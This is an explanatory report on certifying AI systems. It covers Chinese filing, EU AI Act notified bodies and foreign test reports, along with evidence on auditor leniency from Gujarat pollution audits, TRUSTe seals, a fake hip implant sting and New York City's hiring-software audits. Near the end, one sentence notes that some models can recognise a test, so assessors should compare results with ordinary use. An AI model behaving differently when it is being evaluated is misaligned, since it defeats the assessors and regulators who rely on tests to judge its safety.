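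The document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A filing number is therefore evidence that a chatbot met the Chinese state's conditions for public release. It is weak evidence that the chatbot gives reliable medical advice, and buyers abroad may not share the state's idea of unacceptable content.

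In China, certification is separate from filing. Under the *Regulations on Certification and Accreditation*, a body needs state approval before it may issue any certificate, even a voluntary one. A university in Europe can issue a private "safety certificate" without permission, but a Chinese university that set up a certification business without approval would break the law. Some physical products also need compulsory certification, known as CCC. A smart speaker with a chatbot might need a CCC certificate for its electrical safety, while the chatbot would go through filing.

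### When one country accepts another's certifier

None of these foreign approvals replaces an assessment that the EU AI Act requires. However, Article 39 of the Act allows a body established outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the requirements of Article 31 or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

Such deals, usually called mutual recognition agreements, normally leave each side's product rules unchanged and let bodies in one country assess products against the other's rules. An American body acting under Article 39 would therefore have to assess the stadium software against the AI Act, and its designation as a verifier in California would not be enough. The Act's recitals encourage the Commission to pursue these agreements, but the existing ones were written for other products, and none appears to cover the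 AI Act.

The record with other products suggests that recognition can be fragile. The EU and the US signed an agreement in 1998 that included an annex on electrical safety, but the EU suspended the annex after a dispute over how OSHA would recognise European laboratories. Switzerland's agreement with the EU on medical devices worked for years. But when new EU rules took effect in May 2021 and the two sides had not updated the agreement, Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market, even though their devices were no worse than before.

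Accreditation bodies have their own arrangements, under which they inspect one another's work and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Two global associations long ran these arrangements, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF for certifiers, and they merged at the start of 2026. A European reader can therefore have some confidence in a report from an accredited laboratory in Ohio. But the arrangements are agreements between accreditors and do not give the laboratory a notified body's powers.

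A foreign company can also set up a subsidiary in the EU, which must itself meet the requirements for notified bodies. British bodies lost their status as EU notified bodies when the UK left the single market, and BSI now performs that role through a Dutch subsidiary.

### A US laboratory's report in an EU assessment

Suppose the provider of the stadium software is based in Texas and wants to sell version 4.2 in Spain in 2028. No standards cover all the requirements yet, so it needs a notified body. It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. It already has a report from an Ohio laboratory that a US accreditation body has accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 for this kind of test.

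The laboratory tested 6,000 randomly chosen spectators and found two false matches. The observed rate is about 0.03%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%. That is below the provider's own limit of one in 500, or 0.2%, so the software passes on these figures.

1. The provider puts the signed and dated report in its technical documentation, with the test data and the reasons for its limit.

2. The notified body checks whether the laboratory's accreditation covered this test method and whether it tested version 4.2 with the settings that the provider will sell. If the laboratory is also recognised by OSHA, that adds nothing here, because OSHA recognised it to test equipment for workplace safety.

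3. The notified body asks whether the test fits the intended use. The Ohio stadium had bright, even lighting and cameras at eye level. The Spanish one has floodlights and cameras high above the gates, so the 0.1% bound may not hold there.

4. It therefore asks for another test in Spain. If that test finds no false matches, it needs about 1,500 spectators to support a limit of one in 500, because three divided by 1,500 is 0.2%. The provider can arrange this test.

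5. The notified body assesses everything else that Annex VII requires before it decides on the certificate.

The American report saved the provider from repeating 6,000 trials, but the notified body is responsible for the decision to rely on it. The notified body might prefer to hire the Ohio laboratory as a subcontractor. That would be legally riskier, because Article 33 requires subcontractors to meet the requirements of Article 31, including that they be established under the law of a member state. Read literally, this excludes a laboratory established only in Ohio.

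## Does outside certification catch unsafe products?

Outside assessors catch some unsafe products, but they can miss many when the companies they assess choose and pay them and nobody checks their work. The best evidence is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. Nobody appears to have measured whether certified AI systems cause less harm than uncertified ones, so the evidence here comes from other products and from New York City's audits of hiring software.

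### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system's rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, some auditors were probably making up their readings.

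The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly put about half of them into a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
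- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas. Back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
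|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the trial.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme polluters. The average reduction also depends on a few very high readings under the old system, and it drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

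The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But auditors in the reformed system started reporting noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial also does not show that outside audits work better than self-assessment, because both groups of factories had outside auditors.

The method would carry over best to AI tests that produce a number. For example, a second laboratory could repeat the count of false matches for the stadium software and compare it with the first laboratory's report. A notified body's opinion that a provider manages its risks adequately would be much harder to back-check, because two honest assessors could disagree. The size of the effect may not carry over at all, because a large European testing company has more to lose from inventing data than a small audit firm in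 Gujarat, though both have the same reason to keep their clients happy.

### Why certified websites were less trustworthy

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, and the US Federal Trade Commission later pursued the company for skipping its annual checks. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) investigated whether sites with a TRUSTe seal deserved more trust than those without one.

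In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The gap remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

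Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A bigger limitation is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged sites by different criteria. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal was a bad guide to whether a site would treat its visitors decently, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its rules.

Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, because untrustworthy sites were especially keen to get a seal and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. Its income came from the sites it certified, so stricter rules would have cost it money. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

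TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. This is evidence of some screening, but a certifier can reject 12% of its applicants and still approve a worse group than the sites that never applied. Edelman found that BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did have some positive value, so his results don't count against all private certificates.

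### A good assessor with bad applicants

Suppose 10% of all CV-screening tools are unsafe. An assessor who offers a private certificate passes 95% of the safe tools and 30% of the unsafe ones. The result depends heavily on who applies:

| | Applicants resemble the whole market | Unsafe tools apply more often |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tools among 1,000 applicants | 900 | 700 |
| Unsafe tools among 1,000 applicants | 100 | 300 |
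| Safe tools certified | 855 | 665 |
| Unsafe tools certified | 30 | 90 |
| Unsafe share of certified tools | 3.4% | 11.9% |

The assessor is equally good in both cases and rejects 70% of the unsafe tools. But in the second case, an employer who picks a certified tool at random is more likely to get an unsafe one than an employer who picks at random from the whole market. With this assessor, that happens whenever more than about 26% of applicants are unsafe. A stricter assessor who rejected 90% of unsafe tools would reduce the unsafe share of certified tools in the second case from 11.9% to 4.3%.

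These numbers are only illustrative, and selection can also work the other way. Careful providers may be the first to apply because they expect to pass. For private AI certificates such as AIUC-1, nobody seems to have measured which kind of provider applies more.

If the law requires every provider to get an assessment, as the AI Act may for biometric systems, unsafe systems can't be over-represented just because their providers were keener to apply. But a provider with a weak product can still look for a lenient assessor.

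### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 the medical journal *BMJ* and the British newspaper *The Daily Telegraph* tested how easily a manufacturer could get an unsafe medical device certified in Europe. Their reporters invented a metal hip implant based on a model that had been recalled worldwide over safety. They presented it to 14 notified bodies, the organisations that certify such devices, in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes how the reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company and discussed a European licence in an office in Seoul.

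Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices* reports that the implant's paperwork warned that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. Even so, notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'.

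Some staff also allegedly gave advice on marketing. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* describes an executive in Budapest who suggested ways to present the Chinese implant as a European product. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that the country's health authority found that notified bodies there had not certified the implant, signed a contract or even made an offer. That finding doesn't rule out improper advice in a meeting.

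The reporters' investigation cannot show what share of notified bodies were lenient, because they did not choose the 14 bodies at random and a provisional approval is not a certificate. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body, since a certificate from any notified body lets it sell the product throughout the EU.

The same is true under the AI Act. Providers may not apply to two notified bodies at once, but they can apparently ask several for quotations and choose the most accommodating. Authorities could run a similar test by submitting a fictitious face-recognition system whose test report shows far more false matches for dark-skinned people, and seeing which notified bodies object.

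### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the most direct evidence on AI auditors. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, and to publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. However, the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

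#### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes searching for information about each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably didn't use software the law covers, and others may have put the information where the students couldn't find it.

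Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same CV-screening tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no way to check, so they could not calculate how many employers were breaking the law.

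The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests that these clients withheld audits because a bad result could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case, which might cost an employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

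#### What the audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain many ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8.

The auditors also didn't know the race or sex of some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group in question. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

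Some auditors used artificial data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit didn't measure how the software treats real people. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that published the audit.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells auditing software, raise some of the same problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They question the law's metrics and the reliability of the data, though they may benefit if the law demands more thorough audits.

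Part of the trouble is that, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the law doesn't specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

#### What the official review found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

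Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers whose audits researchers had already found, so the department's examination could not have caught an employer that had published nothing. Both write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

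The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

The department may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes it as more aggressive, with more money and staff, though that doesn't show it is enforcing this particular law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

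The EU's rules avoid part of New York's problem, because the EU database will show how many providers have claimed that their tools pose no significant risk. Authorities will still have to find providers that neither registered nor assessed their tools.

### Comparisons by the testing industry

TIC Council, the trade association for testing companies, has promoted market surveys in which products with third-party certificates had dangerous faults far less often than products that manufacturers had assessed themselves. The association's members sell those certificates, so the results need careful checking.

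Sampling matters most. A well-known brand may both pay for a certificate and build a safer toaster, in which case its certified toasters would do better even if the certifier had never inspected them. A fair survey would pick certified and uncertified toasters at random from the same price range and not tell the testers which were certified. Even a fair survey's results would apply poorly to AI, because a toaster doesn't change after sale and laboratories have long had standard tests for electric shock and fire.

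### What would make assessors more reliable?

Random assignment would stop providers from choosing a lenient assessor. It requires enough qualified assessors, and there may be very few for biometric systems in 2027. It could also assign a complicated system to an assessor who needs months to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. In the EU, providers of some biometric systems already can't choose their assessor, because the Commission appoints the notified body.

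If the provider still pays the assessor directly, the assessor may want to please the provider. A pooled fund, paid for by a levy on all providers, would weaken that incentive. The fee must also cover the real cost of the work. In Gujarat, the fee was nearly twice the usual market price. A large multimodal system takes longer to assess than a simple CV filter, so the fund could set a rate for each type of system instead of one flat fee.

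Back-checks are probably the most useful addition, because assessors have little reason to fear a penalty for false reports if nobody looks for them. They don't have to be very frequent. If an assessor files 10 false reports a year and an authority repeats a random fifth of all tests, the authority has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of the 10. The authority would need its own testers and access to the system, and it would have to keep its testers from colluding with the assessors. For models that can recognise a test, it should also compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use.

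Duflo and colleagues estimate that Gujarat's whole package cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call the estimate tentative, and it leaves out some of the factories' costs for reducing pollution. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for AI with much confidence, because harms such as a wrongful ejection or a missed job are much harder to price than a known quantity of pollution.

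Public reports let outsiders find mistakes, as researchers did in New York. But if companies choose whether to publish, readers will mostly see the good results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. The assessor could send its report directly to the agency so that the client could not suppress it. Detailed reports may expose trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak, so authorities could publish the results and keep the sensitive evidence confidential.

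Making assessors liable gives them a reason to investigate warning signs, and it can compensate victims when the manufacturer is bankrupt, as in the PIP breast implant cases. But those cases took years, and liability would make insurance more expensive, which might drive small university laboratories out of the market. Liability would do little to improve audits of CV-screening tools, because rejected applicants may never suspect the software.

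### Could self-assessment do as well?

Self-assessment with strong enforcement could be much cheaper than outside assessment of every product. Suppose 500 providers each sell one CV-screening tool and a thorough outside assessment costs €40,000. Assessing every tool would cost €20 million. An authority could instead test a random tenth of them for €2 million and fine the providers it found had made false declarations.

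This works only if the expected fine exceeds what a provider saves by cheating. If skipping proper tests saves €200,000 and the authority catches one cheat in 20, the fine must be more than €4 million. The AI Act's maximum fine is high enough for a large company, but small and medium-sized companies can be fined no more than 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that is €300,000, so the authority would have to catch more than two cheats in three. An order to withdraw the product might deter such a company more than the fine.

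More inspections alone may not be enough. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some factories, and compliance rose only slightly. They suspected that inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra, randomly assigned visits than on the visits the regulator chose. An AI authority would probably do better to combine random tests with complaints and incident reports that help it find the worst systems.

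Self-assessment is easiest to defend when an authority can detect the problem after sale and the harm is reversible. An authority could test a CV-screening tool by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. If the tool is biased, the employer can reconsider the people it rejected, although some will have lost months of work. A fault in stroke-detection software may go unnoticed until a patient dies, which is a good reason to have an outsider test the software before any hospital uses it.
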